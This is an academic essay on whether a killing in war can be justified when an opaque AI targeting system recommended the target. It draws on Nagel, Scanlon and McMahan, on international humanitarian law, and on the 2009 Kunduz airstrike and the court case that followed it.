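# Giving reasons for a killing when an AI system recommended the target and no one can say why

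## How an AI system comes to recommend a target, and in what ways it can be opaque

Armed forces have used computers to help plan attacks for decades. More recently they have added AI systems that search phone records, drone footage and intelligence files, then propose people and places to attack. Such a proposal is a targeting recommendation, which leaves the decision to a human. The United States, Israel and Ukraine reportedly use such systems.

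Some of these systems are opaque, meaning that their users cannot find out why a system produced a given output. This is a moral problem as well as a technical one. The philosopher Thomas Nagel defended an influential view of the ethics of war, according to which a person who kills must be able to justify the killing to the person killed. Commanders and investigators also ask for reasons. If nobody can explain the recommendation behind a strike, it is unclear what reasons, if any, anyone can still give for the strike.

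### From raw data to a strike

Software that gathers, ranks or proposes information for a human who decides is called a decision-support system. Navigation apps are one example, as Arthur Holland Michel notes in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a 2024 report for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) sort the military versions by whether they describe (a vehicle is here), predict (it will probably move tonight) or prescribe (strike it with this weapon). One system can do all three.

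In an invented case, an army is fighting a militia near a town. It has drone video and records of which phone called which, when and from where. It also has a database of places that lists a warehouse on the edge of town as a militia depot. A man drives a delivery van to that warehouse most mornings.

A model scores every phone in the district for its resemblance to the phones of militia couriers. Engineers gave a program the records of known couriers' phones and of ordinary phones, and the program adjusted its internal numbers until its outputs separated the two groups, so no one wrote the scoring rule. The driver's phone scores 0.91 out of 1. Couriers and people who deliver furniture both make many short stops on a regular route, but the score does not show whether the stops affected it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly ran a programme of this type, Skynet, on data from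 Pakistan's mobile network. It gave high scores to suspected couriers, and the scores informed drone strikes, though Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that the scores were probably only one part of the process.

Meanwhile a second model, trained to recognise objects in pictures, marks the van and two lorries outside the warehouse. The database supplies the word "depot", which an analyst entered eight years ago, before the building became a furniture store. Someone in the army may well know about the change without the record having been corrected. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), the US instruction on preparing targets, only accounts with a particular authority code can alter validated records in the central military intelligence database. Other producers of intelligence must ask the responsible office to make the change.

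The platform then merges everything into one point on a map, labelled "militia depot, courier present, confidence 87 per cent, recommend strike". The ICRC gives a similar example, an "85% confidence prediction" that a vehicle is an enemy tank, with advice to hit it with long-range artillery. A single figure doesn't show how the pieces of evidence behind it are related. If the phone model gave weight to visits to listed militia sites, the platform has counted the eight-year-old entry twice, once directly and once through the phone score, so two pieces of evidence that seem to confirm each other are really one.

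From here people take over. An analyst compares the point with recent images and opens a target folder. In the US procedure, according to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*, intelligence agencies vet a target before approval, and the folder should already cover collateral damage and the intelligence the strike would gain or lose. A lawyer reads the folder and considers whether the law allows the attack. A commander reads a summary and approves. In the invented case, none of them has looked at the driver's calls. The commander relied on a folder written by an analyst who had relied on a label and a number.

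Real systems can shorten this chain. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026) describes how a user of the US military's Maven Smart System can select a vehicle that a model has boxed in yellow, compare the available weapons by time, distance and fuel, and order the strike on the same screen. One regional command fed the system from 179 data sources in 2024. In exercises, a cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq-war cell with more than 2,000. This saves labour, but it also leaves far fewer people who handled the underlying material and could later describe it.

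How carefully the remaining people check is disputed. Many worry about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) argues that speed, volume and smooth interfaces increasingly lead operators to approve outputs without questioning the underlying intelligence. By contrast, *Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract is reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), reports a large experiment that tested a close copy of a real targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They strongly distrusted the algorithm, especially in scenarios with high collateral damage. This counts against the idea that soldiers defer to machines by default, but it leaves open how tired analysts behave after hundreds of recommendations in a week.

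### Who takes the last step

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) distinguishes these weapons from decision-support systems by their role in the targeting cycle, which runs from setting goals through identifying targets and carrying out the attack to assessing the result. Autonomous weapons work only in the attack phase, where they execute decisions that humans made beforehand in general terms, such as which type of object to hit. Decision-support systems can work across the cycle, but a human makes the specific decision to attack. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will therefore attack unless something prevents it, while the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only if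 a person accepts the output and acts on it.

The same equipment can fall on either side of this line. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system engages without the operator. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that the software behind Maven can be set up so that a human approves a target and the system makes the connection from sensor to weapon. This is still decision support because a human takes the last step, but that step is only to approve the target.

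Blanchard and Bruun warn that passive approval can turn a decision-support system into an autonomous weapon in practice. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, draw on reported Israeli practice to argue that such systems already take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that it is wrong to see them as harmless aids. Both points concern how much the human contributes, but even someone who approves a target with little scrutiny can be asked for reasons, though they may not have any.

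### Three sources of opacity

Scott Sullivan's *Targeting in the Black Box* (Lieber Institute, 2024) lists three sources of opacity, taken from computer science: deliberate concealment, users' lack of technical knowledge, and a mismatch between how a model works and how people think. Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy, expects military systems to suffer from all three.

States conceal how their targeting systems work, often for good reason, since an enemy who knew the criteria could evade them. The news site The Intercept published internal documents about one such system, the NSA's Skynet, in 2015. Without a leak like that, a man in Pakistan with a high score could hardly have known that scores existed, however well the NSA's own staff understood them. This kind of secrecy is not specific to machine learning. Armies also hide the names of human informants, whose handlers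 still know who they are.

A system can be opaque even to people with full access to it if they lack technical knowledge. The "85% confidence" a commander sees beside a tank symbol may be a raw score that engineers never checked against results in that terrain. A commander who doesn't know this could easily assume that 85 out of 100 such vehicles turn out to be tanks, when the true rate could be much lower. An engineer could explain the difference in a few minutes. Older, rule-based software, which follows rules its programmers wrote, can be opaque in the same way. Holland Michel gives the example of a tool that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. An officer who has never seen the formula cannot say why the tool gave its answer, but the tool always gives the same output for the same input, and anyone who learns the formula can check the answer by hand.

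Neither clearance nor training removes the mismatch. A model that draws a box around a vehicle in drone video is typically a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or even billions of adjustable numbers. Each detection results from a vast number of small calculations on the brightness of individual pixels. Sullivan argues both that there are too many calculations for anyone to follow and that following them would not help much, because the steps do not correspond to thoughts such as "it has a launcher on the roof". The mismatch is the only source of opacity on the list that is specific to machine learning, and it varies in degree, since a very small learned model can be as readable as a checklist. Explanation tools are designed to reduce the mismatch in large models. Many AI researchers believe that more accurate models tend to be less explainable, which gives armies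 a motive to accept opacity, though Sullivan doubts that the trade-off always holds.

The furniture store in the invented case doesn't fit neatly into any of these kinds of opacity. The mistake is in a dated database entry that any clerk with access could have looked up. But Woodcock and Dorsey point out that integrated interfaces make it hard for operators to find out where data came from and how good it is. A commander can therefore fail to know something ordinary, and it would be a mistake to blame the neural network for that.

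### What caused the output, what justifies the attack, and who must answer

*I, Black Box* (Kovite, 2019) begins with a remark by Liz O'Sullivan, who had quit a job in protest at her company's work. She observed that even programmers often cannot know why an algorithm reached its result, and that once autonomous weapons are in use and someone asks "Why did you kill that person", having no answer "simply will not do". Her first "why" asks for a cause, while the second asks for a justification and assumes that someone is there to give it.

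An explanation here means an account of what caused an output or an action, whether or not it shows the action to be right. A justifying reason is a fact that counts in favour of an act, such as the fact that the person attacked is a fighter. Either can be present without the other. Suppose engineers establish that the van driver, who delivers sofas, scored 0.91 because of his short stops and his visits to a listed site. That fully explains the score but gives no good reason to kill him. Suppose instead that the driver had been working for the militia, and that a drone had filmed him unloading rockets at a firing position. The army would then have a justifying reason that it could state and check, even if nobody learned what had produced the score.

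Explanations still help to justify a killing. If the army's only evidence is the score, the strength of that evidence depends on what went into the score, and the army can't tell what that was if the score is opaque.

Who must answer for the attack is a separate question. The ICRC holds that responsibility for legal judgements rests with individuals and their commanders and cannot pass to a machine. A commander can therefore be fully answerable for a strike without having an explanation of the recommendation or a justification for acting on it. It can still be hard to identify who is responsible. Blanchard and Bruun describe a "many hands problem" for autonomous weapons, whose behaviour reflects choices by many people from design to use. They expect it to be similarly hard to trace how a decision-support system produced its output. In the warehouse case, the people involved would include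 the engineers who chose the training examples, the office that let the record go out of date, the analyst, the lawyer and the commander.

### The rules of war that apply

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, sets the standards for a strike. Its main targeting rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified it, but Blanchard and Bruun also trace the same rules to customary law, which can bind states that haven't joined the treaty.

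Under the principle of distinction, attackers may target only fighters and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, though what counts as a direct part is contested. A US naval handbook that Sullivan quotes in the Lieber Institute post does not define the term and says that combatants should make an "honest determination" from the facts available. Sullivan objects to opaque systems because a commander can hardly make an honest determination about facts the system does not show.

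Article 57 of the Protocol also requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is neither civilian nor a civilian object. For the warehouse, that might mean checking the date of the database entry and watching the loading bay for a day. The ICRC thinks the output of one decision-support system is unlikely to be enough on its own.

Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. A model may estimate how many people are in a building, but weighing the harm to them against the value of a depot at a particular point in a campaign takes judgement. Germany holds that military advantage allows "no abstract calculations".

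Whether a commander has followed these rules depends on what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time, including what the commander should have known. An honest mistake can therefore be lawful, and the commander who destroys the furniture store may have broken no rule if the checks were reasonable. How much checking is reasonable depends partly on how much time there was. According to CSIS, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran. That averages out at one every 86 seconds, although many teams work in parallel. Woodcock and Dorsey fear that once such a pace becomes normal, it will lower the standard for what counts as feasible or reasonable. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) rejects a lower standard, arguing that an army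 that deliberately shortens its own time for verification cannot use the lack of time as an excuse.

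## Nagel's test: could the killing be justified to the person killed?

A commander who made reasonable checks and still destroyed a furniture store may have broken no law. The driver's family could still ask what the driver had done to be killed. According to Nagel's *War and Massacre* (1972), attackers need an answer to that question that concerns the driver himself. Nagel wrote the essay during the Vietnam War, when American aircraft were bombing and strafing villages that might have held guerrillas. He wanted to show that some limits on warfare hold even when breaking them would be useful.

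### Hostility and its proper object

Nagel contrasts utilitarian reasoning, which is concerned with what will happen as a result of an act, with absolutist reasoning, which is concerned with what the agent is doing to people. Absolutism rules out some acts, such as murder and torture, however much good they would bring. Nagel defends absolutism, but he accepts that refusing to do a terrible thing may sometimes have such bad consequences that a person sees no choice but to do it. Even then, the person can't claim that the act was justified.

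Absolutism is puzzling because it lets a soldier do dreadful things to some people but not to others. Nagel explains this by treating hostility as a relation between persons. Anyone who treats a person with hostility must justify it by "something about that person which makes the treatment appropriate". If a man is throwing grenades at your position, you may fire a machine gun at him because that responds to the threat he poses, but you may not machine-gun his wife and children to distract him, even if that would stop him just as well. Nagel finds the same rule in ordinary conflicts. A candidate who fears an opponent's policies may attack the policies, but may not blackmail the opponent over his wife's alcoholism.

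The relevant fact about the person is the threat he poses, which has little to do with guilt. Nagel thinks a soldier may kill a reluctant conscript who is driving a tank towards him, but not a hairdresser in an enemy city who supports his government's evil policies. People who supply an army are harder to classify. Nagel would allow attacks on those who contribute to its weapons and logistics, but not on those, such as farmers, who only meet soldiers' needs as human beings. In the invented case of the van driver, carrying rockets would therefore make him a target, while carrying bread or sofas would not. A score computed from phone records does not show what was in the van.

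Nagel says an attack becomes a "purely bureaucratic operation" when nothing about the victim accounts for it. The attackers may be trying to reach their real enemy through the victim, or they may feel no hostility towards anyone and just be taking the easiest path to a goal. He doesn't object to procedure as such. Surgery is impersonal too, but a surgeon responds to the patient's needs, and the patient can understand the operation in that way.

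Nagel then asks what an attacker could say to the victim. A soldier could say "It's either you or me" while bayoneting an enemy. A rescuer could tell someone left behind in a fire that there were others to save. But a torturer can't sensibly ask a prisoner to understand that his fingernails must come out because the army needs his confederates' names. Nor could anyone have told the people of Hiroshima that they had to burn to give their government an incentive to surrender.

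Nagel calls this link between absolutism and justification to the victim "tentative", and himself objects that a utilitarian who thought the bombing of Hiroshima was right would be willing to say so to the victims. He replies that the utilitarian is offering a justification to the world at large and expecting the victim, as a reasonable person, to appreciate it. In Nagel's view, treating someone horribly puts the attacker in a special relation to that person, and the attacker may have to defend the act by pointing to features of that relation. He calls this kind of justification interpersonal and the utilitarian's administrative, and admits that the idea "needs much more development".

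One administrative justification for AI targeting would be that the system is right nine times in ten and that strikes on its recommendations will shorten the war. This might be a good reason for a defence ministry to buy the system, but an officer could give the same justification to everyone on the target list, whatever each of them had done.

### The argument against an opaque recommendation

Nagel's essay does not discuss computers, but his principle suggests an argument against killing on the strength of an opaque recommendation:

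1. It is permissible to kill a person deliberately in war only if the attackers could give a justifying reason to those with a claim to it, and that reason must be a fact about the person.
2. The attackers can give such a reason only if they have good grounds for believing it.
3. The attackers' only ground for killing this person is that an opaque system recommended it.
4. "The system marked you" states nothing about the person.
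5. So the attackers cannot give the reason they need, and the killing is impermissible.

Premise 1 is a version of the reasons requirement, the claim that a killing is permissible only if the killers could give reasons for it to the people entitled to them. Premise 3 limits the argument to a fairly narrow set of cases. The argument doesn't apply if the army has other evidence, such as drone footage of the driver unloading rockets.

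Premise 4 is the contested one. A defender of the system would say that "the system marked you" is short for "you are a militia courier, and our evidence is a reliable system". People often rely on things they don't understand. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) give the example of paracetamol, which people have trusted for decades although researchers still don't fully know how it works. They argue that trust in a drug comes much more from clinical trials and credible regulators than from knowledge of its mechanism.

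Nagel's wording also helps the defender. He writes that hostile attitudes respond to "real or presumed" characteristics of the victim. A commander who sincerely believes the driver is a courier is attacking him for a presumed characteristic, even if there is very little evidence for that belief. Nagel was mainly concerned with attackers who know their victims are harmless, and he says almost nothing about attackers who are unsure who their victims are. Premise 2, which requires good grounds, therefore needs other support.

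I think premise 4 is too strong as it stands.

The word "courier" is a claim about the driver, but the output alone gives him, or someone acting on his behalf, nothing to check. A score of 0.91 means that his phone resembles couriers' phones in some respect that nobody can name. If the army said that he had carried rockets to the ridge on Tuesday, his employer could produce Tuesday's delivery sheet, but nobody can rebut a resemblance without knowing what it consists of. Test results might show that such scores are usually right. That would be evidence about people with phones like his, and the Lavender system in Gaza shows how hard it is to turn such evidence into a reason for killing one of them. The argument is therefore strongest against strikes that rest on the output alone, and it does not apply to strikes where analysts used the output as a lead and then found out what the person was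 doing.

### Why attackers might owe reasons to each person

T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, contractualism, supports the demand for good grounds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains it, an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject. Objections to a principle are weighed one person at a time, so small benefits to many people cannot together outweigh one person's much graver complaint. People can object to how a principle treats them as well as to how much it burdens them. For example, someone may reject a rule that assigns burdens by race even if a lottery would have given them the same burden.

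Consider a principle that lets armies kill anyone whom a sufficiently accurate system marks, even if no one can say why. The driver could object that this principle makes him less secure, which is a better objection than that he might be killed by mistake, since any principle that permits war carries that risk. *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (Scanlon, 2025) says that people have reason to want assurance that others will not harm them, on top of their reasons for wanting to avoid each particular harm. If armies may attack only people who fight or carry weapons, the driver can partly protect himself by staying away from rockets. He has no idea which habits to avoid if the system can mark him for reasons no one can state.

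Scanlon's method also requires weighing the reasons of the soldiers and civilians whom the militia is shelling. They may want the army to use the system if it finds launch crews that analysts would miss. Contractualism therefore doesn't rule out all opaque recommendations. The driver's objection is very strong when the army could have watched the warehouse for a day at little risk, and weaker when rockets are about to land on a town.

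In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Behrends, Basl and Grant (2023) argue more generally that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using an automated system sometimes violates these duties. The duties cover how decision-makers form beliefs and how they act on them. For a commander, consideration would at least include looking at available evidence that the driver sells furniture.

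Other philosophers start from the person who has to answer for an act. Gardner (2004), in *The Mark of Responsibility*, observes that people want their wrongs to have been justified or, failing that, excused. Besides wanting to avoid the consequences, he thought, rational beings want to be able to give a good account of themselves. "The system recommended him, and I had been told it was reliable" may excuse a commander who killed an innocent man, but it does not justify the killing.

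Answering for a killing also requires someone to answer to. Gardner's *Relations of Responsibility* (2011) opens with the legal philosopher Antony Duff's claim that a responsible person is answerable to someone with the standing to call that person to account. Stephen Darwall gives this standing to people in general, because he understands a moral obligation as something others have the authority to demand of us. On his view, the driver could demand an account from the army without being a judge or a fellow citizen. Reed's *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* starts from a similar ethical assumption, that when someone is killed, people are entitled to call other people to account for it.

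A further objection to leaving a decision about harm to an algorithm is that present systems can calculate that a strike meets certain criteria, but cannot recognise a person's right not to be killed as a moral reason or care about getting the decision right. If the algorithm decides, perhaps no one has considered the victim's claim at all. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* holds that humans still respect the people affected as long as they make the decision to kill or to act on a decision-support system's output. This seems too weak a condition, because a human can consider the driver's claim, but a commander who approves a label without asking what it is based on has hardly done so.

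### Whether only the facts matter

Jeff McMahan's work on the ethics of killing in war suggests a more basic objection to the reasons requirement. He holds that people become liable to attack, and so lose their protection from it, when they are morally responsible for a threat of wrongful harm. This responsibility does not depend on what anyone else knows or can say. Suppose the driver knowingly carried rockets for an unjust attack, and the score was the army's only evidence. If killing him was necessary and proportionate, he was liable and the strike did not wrong him. An innocent furniture seller would not be liable, however well documented the army's file on him was.

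Scanlon's view of intention gives this objection some support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he denies that an agent's intention bears directly on whether an act is permissible. Many people think a pilot may bomb a military target knowing that some civilians nearby will die, but may not kill the same number of civilians to demoralise the population. Scanlon explains such differences without making the agent's aim decisive. If the commander's motives don't settle whether a strike is permissible, it is hard to see why a model's inner workings should.

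Babic and colleagues apply a similar distinction to AI. They distinguish the reasons that justify an action, which they call normative reasons, from motivating reasons, the ones that moved someone to act. In their example, an algorithm has placed a patient named Tom low in the queue for a kidney. They argue that Tom is owed a justification of his place based on considerations such as medical need and the chance of a successful transplant, not an account of how the algorithm works. They compare this to an appeal court, which reviews the reasons in a judge's written opinion without trying to discover what really moved the judge.

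These arguments succeed against the view that a killing is wrong simply because nobody can explain the software. But the reasons requirement is for a justifying reason, and a commander can't consult the facts about liability directly. A man who fires through a closed door without knowing who is behind it might happen to hit a murderer who was about to attack. The murderer may have no complaint, but the man who fired was prepared to kill whoever stood there. Likewise, whether the driver was wronged is a separate question from whether the commander was permitted to order the strike on the available evidence. The reasons requirement is a plausible answer to the second question, but its defenders should concede that it does not settle whether the driver was wronged.

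The kidney case also differs from the driver's because the hospital has Tom's medical records, so a doctor can judge whether his place is fair without knowing how the algorithm ranked him. The army may have nothing on the driver except the score. It then needs either an explanation of the score or strong evidence that such scores are reliable, and Babic and colleagues themselves require a model to be reliable as well as justifiable. Scanlon allows that intentions can help to predict what an agent will do, and knowing what produced a score can similarly help to predict the model's mistakes. If the driver's score came from short stops on a regular route, the model will probably make the same mistake about other delivery drivers.

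McMahan's theory may make the commander's task harder. McMahan rejects the traditional view that soldiers on both sides are equally legitimate targets, and argues that those who fight justly in a just war are not liable to attack. An attacker who accepts this needs to know more about the people on the other side than whether they are fighters.

### Distant soldiers, bystanders and the dead

Ordinary warfare seems to break the reasons requirement all the time. An artillery crew shelling a trench 20 kilometres away knows nothing about the individuals in it. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, makes the same point about an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates, and about mines, which kill whoever triggers them. He thinks a relationship of respect may still be possible between the officer who authorises an attack and the people it kills, even if the officer doesn't know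 who they are. *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016) goes further and argues that the moral line between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones is illusory.

The best reply is that a reason can be about a person without being unique to that person. The crew could tell each soldier in the trench, "You are a member of the army that is attacking us." Each soldier knows this is true, and one who wants to stop being a target can surrender. But the van driver wears no uniform, so the army has to infer that he belongs to the militia. If the inference is opaque, he does not know what he is supposed to have done.

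This reply doesn't cover every accepted weapon. Sparrow notes that many people are already uneasy about landmines and anonymous long-range killing, so comparing AI with them may count against the older weapons rather than justify the new ones. In a footnote, Nagel raises but doesn't pursue the possibility that modern war is too impersonal and large-scale to be an acceptable form of hostility, in which case absolutism would amount to pacifism in practice. Anyone who uses his principle against opaque targeting still has to explain why it wouldn't also rule out much ordinary shelling.

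Bystanders pose a different problem, because attackers who kill them as a side effect do not claim that anything about them justified killing them. The doctrine of double effect sometimes permits people to cause a harm they may not cause deliberately, if it is only a side effect, but Nagel doubts that the doctrine always gives clear answers. In his example, an air force bombs a village of a hundred people, twenty of whom it believes to be guerrillas. The air force may call the deaths of the other eighty a side effect, but it makes no attempt to tell the villagers apart, and Nagel thinks the bombers are clearly slaughtering civilians.

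Attackers can't justify a strike to a bystander unless they can explain why they chose the target. If the driver was about to deliver rockets, the army could tell the family of a shop assistant who died beside him why it struck, why it did not wait and what it did to limit the harm. The family might reject this argument, but they could assess it. If the army can't say why it attacked the driver because no one can explain the recommendation, it also has nothing to weigh against the shop assistant's death, and both deaths are left without a justification.

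Nagel's examples do not depend on a real conversation, so his test can apply even though the dead cannot hear reasons and attackers rarely explain themselves to people they are about to kill. He imagines telling a child who resists painful surgery that the operation is meant to help, and that the child would see this if able to understand it. Scanlon likewise holds that morality rests on the reasons people have to accept or reject principles, and he regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests that morality rests on an actual or hypothetical agreement. The driver had reason to reject a principle that allowed his killing, whether or not he ever heard of it. Because he is dead, he can't point out the army's mistake, so others need to be able to do it for him.

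### What the family, the commander and the investigator need

The driver's family need an allegation specific enough to dispute, with a date, a place and a load they can check, rather than just the conclusion that "he was a militia courier." An army can often give these details without revealing which informant or sensor supplied them. If the allegation is true, a description of the model is of little use to the family. If it is false, the army owes them an admission of the mistake, and their claim to compensation should not wait until someone works out which engineer, clerk or officer was to blame.

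The family of the person killed may have nowhere to press their claim to an answer. On Duff's account, as Reed describes it, a person answers before the law for what he did to another because both belong to the same unit of accountability, typically a nation-state. A family in Pakistan and a drone commander in the United States do not share such a unit. Darwall's theory would still give the family the moral standing to demand an answer, but it can't give them a court that would hear the demand.

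The commander needs a justifying reason before the strike, while there is still time to call it off. If the commander has only the score, an explanation of it could help the commander decide what to check. A commander who learns that the score came from short stops and visits to the warehouse could ask who else makes such trips and what the warehouse now contains. This works only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly identifies what produced the score. If the checks turn up nothing and there is no other evidence about the driver, the commander can truthfully say only that a system recommended him as a target.

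An investigator needs to know both what justified the strike and what caused it. Reed uses the term "forensic accountability" for an obligation to inform an appropriate authority about one's conduct and justify it. The appeal court that Babic and colleagues describe is a poor model for an investigation, because it generally accepts the trial court's findings of fact. In the warehouse case the mistake is in the facts, and an investigator who accepted the target folder as written would never find the eight-year-old database entry. The investigator needs the original inputs, the model version, the output as the analyst saw it and a record of who checked what. An article in Responsible Statecraft calls for mandatory disclosure of algorithms in post-strike reviews and for independent investigations with binding access, modelled on international aviation rules.

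Investigators may also discover evidence that the commander never had. Rocket parts in the wreckage of the van would be evidence that the driver was liable to attack after all, but they would not show that the commander had good grounds for the killing when ordering it.

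## The Kunduz airstrike of 2009: relying on a human informant

Long before they had AI, commanders relied on sources they could not examine. In the early hours of 4 September 2009, a German colonel, Georg Klein, ordered an airstrike near Kunduz in northern Afghanistan, largely because an informant he never spoke to had reported that everyone at the target was an insurgent. The dead included two brothers aged twelve and eight. Their father, Abdul Hanan, spent more than ten years asking courts whether Germany had properly investigated the strike.

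### What Klein knew that night

Klein commanded the German base at Kunduz, part of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan (ISAF). On 3 September Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers and killed one of the drivers. The tankers got stuck on a sandbank about seven kilometres from the base. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the fighters then enlisted people from nearby villages to siphon off fuel, but Klein did not know this.

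He did have reason to fear the tankers. The Bundestag's *Stenografisches Protokoll der 6. Sitzung des Verteidigungsausschusses als 1. Untersuchungsausschuss* (2010) records his testimony to a German parliamentary inquiry five months later. He said that attackers had used a tanker in a bombing that killed 39 people in Kandahar on 25 August, and that his base had been warned of spectacular attacks. An ambush had wounded three of his soldiers that day, and two of his companies were hours away.

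An American B-1 bomber found the tankers shortly after midnight, and its crew reported rifles and rocket launchers among the people there. Klein's air controller, the sergeant who spoke to the pilots, estimated from the video that about 70 people were there. When the bomber ran low on fuel, Klein declared "troops in contact" to get replacement aircraft, although none of his soldiers was near the river. Two F-15 jets arrived at about 1.10 a.m. Their infrared cameras showed people only as black spots, as the geographer Derek Gregory notes in *Seeing like a military* (2014).

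The video could not show who these people were, so Klein depended on the informant. A captain questioned the informant by telephone through an interpreter, outside the command post. Klein could not listen in and did not know who the informant or the interpreter was, which he described as normal practice for protecting sources. After the first report, he had the captain ask seven more times, and each time the answer was that only insurgents were present.

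Klein told the Bundestag inquiry that the informant must have had a direct view of the sandbank, because his descriptions matched the video almost perfectly. According to Gregory, however, the informant was himself telephoning other people at the river, his reports apparently passed through five more people before they reached Klein, and the army had graded him C-3, the lowest grade on which it would act. Even if Klein was right about the view, the match proved less than he thought. The informant's correct description of two stuck lorries and a tractor meant that he probably had access to the scene. But the video showed people only as black spots, so it couldn't confirm that those around the lorries were fighters, and the Taliban dressed like everyone else. The informant was Klein's only source on that question, and asking him repeatedly could not provide independent confirmation.

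He inferred the rest from what he knew of the area. Insurgents regularly crossed the river there, and he expected civilians to be at home after midnight during Ramadan. Hanan's lawyers later argued that many civilians were out that night because it was Ramadan.

The pilots had doubts and offered several times to fly low and scatter the people before destroying the trucks. When they asked whether the target was the vehicles or the people, the controller answered that it was the people. One pilot remarked that "something doesn't feel right but I can't put my thumb on it". Klein testified that the proposal for a low pass reached him only once, about ten minutes before the strike. He refused because the people below had already ignored the noise of aircraft for two hours. He chose the smallest bombs available, and two fell at 1.49 a.m.

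About ten minutes later the informant reported some 70 dead and no civilian victims. The controller reported 56 deaths to headquarters, a figure he had calculated by assuming that the bombs had killed 80 per cent of 70 people.

### How many people died

Nobody has established how many people the strike killed. The parliamentary inquiry found reports of between 14 and 142 dead, including between 14 and 113 civilians. An Afghan government commission counted 99 dead and classed 69 as insurgents and 30 as civilians. The United Nations mission in Afghanistan found that the strike killed 74 civilians, many of them children. The German journalist Christoph Reuter and photographer Marcel Mettelsiefen repeatedly visited the families and named 90 civilian victims. Village elders gave Amnesty International a list of 83, which it could not verify. The inquiry's highest civilian figure, 113, matches a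 survey of several villages that the German left-wing party Die Linke cited in its dissent from the inquiry's report.

The German prosecutor gave a much lower estimate of about 50 killed or injured, most of them Taliban. The burning fuel had left many bodies unrecognisable, and villagers had buried the dead within hours. Still, all of these accounts include civilians, so the informant was wrong both before and after the strike.

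### The reasons Germany gave

An early official account, in CENTCOM's *McChrystal promises full accounting of Kunduz strike* (2009), said soldiers had "ascertained there were no civilians present". A NATO investigation board soon contradicted this. According to a leaked copy of its report that Gregory cites, Klein had relied on a single human source, which was "inadequate" for such a complex target even when combined with the video. The board also found that the intelligence had not identified a specific threat to the base that night.

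The parliamentary inquiry concluded that Klein had broken some of ISAF's rules and should not have ordered the strike. It also called his decision understandable, because he had acted to the best of his knowledge to protect his soldiers. In Gardner's terms, this excuses the decision but does not justify it.

Germany's Federal Prosecutor General closed the criminal case on 16 April 2010. The war crime required Klein to have expected, with certainty, excessive harm to civilians, and the prosecutor believed his statement that he had expected none. The strike met the definition of murder in ordinary criminal law, but the prosecutor held that it was lawful under the law of war, which is a defence. He accepted that the villagers who had come for fuel were protected civilians, but found that Klein had no reason to suspect they were there. He added that even several dozen foreseeable civilian deaths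 would not have been out of proportion to the advantage of destroying the tankers and killing the fighters.

None of this gives Hanan a reason that concerns his sons. Klein thought everyone beside the tankers was a fighter, so he did not knowingly accept the sons' deaths as a side effect. He attacked them because he presumed they were fighters. Their father could truthfully be told only that Klein was convinced no one like them was there. This may clear Klein, but it doesn't meet Nagel's demand for a fact about the person attacked. Such a fact existed for the two Taliban commanders who the prosecutor was certain had died.

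Germany paid 5,000 US dollars for each of 91 people killed and 11 injured. The payments were *ex gratia*, meaning that Germany accepted no legal duty to make them. Hanan and another relative sued for compensation and lost in three courts. In 2016 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that individuals cannot claim damages from Germany directly under international law, and that German law on state liability does not cover foreigners whom German forces harm in a conflict abroad. The court added that Klein had breached no duty in any case, because he could not have foreseen that civilians would be present.

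### What the European Court required

Hanan's case in Strasbourg concerned Germany's investigation of the strike, not whether the strike was lawful. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life, and the court has long read it as also requiring states to investigate killings by their agents. The Grand Chamber held that this duty applied to deaths in combat in Afghanistan, in part because only Germany could prosecute its soldiers for serious crimes there.

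An investigation must be capable of establishing the facts, deciding whether the force was justified, and identifying those responsible and, if appropriate, punishing them. The state must take reasonable steps to achieve this but doesn't have to reach a particular result. The investigators must act promptly and be independent of the people involved, both formally and in practice. Where necessary, they must also examine how the operation was planned. War can excuse delays and weaker methods, but the state must still take all reasonable steps to ensure an effective, independent investigation.

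Relatives must have access to the investigation as far as they need it to protect their legitimate interests, and the authorities must tell them the outcome. They have no automatic right to see the whole file, and investigators need not follow every line of inquiry they propose.

Hanan got little more than this minimum. His lawyer filed a complaint and asked for the file on 12 April 2010. The prosecutor closed the case four days later without hearing him, then gave his lawyer access to the unclassified parts of the file in September and sent a redacted decision in October. A German court dismissed Hanan's request to order charges because he had not discussed enough of the evidence. He argued in Strasbourg that this remedy could not work for relatives when the information was classified.

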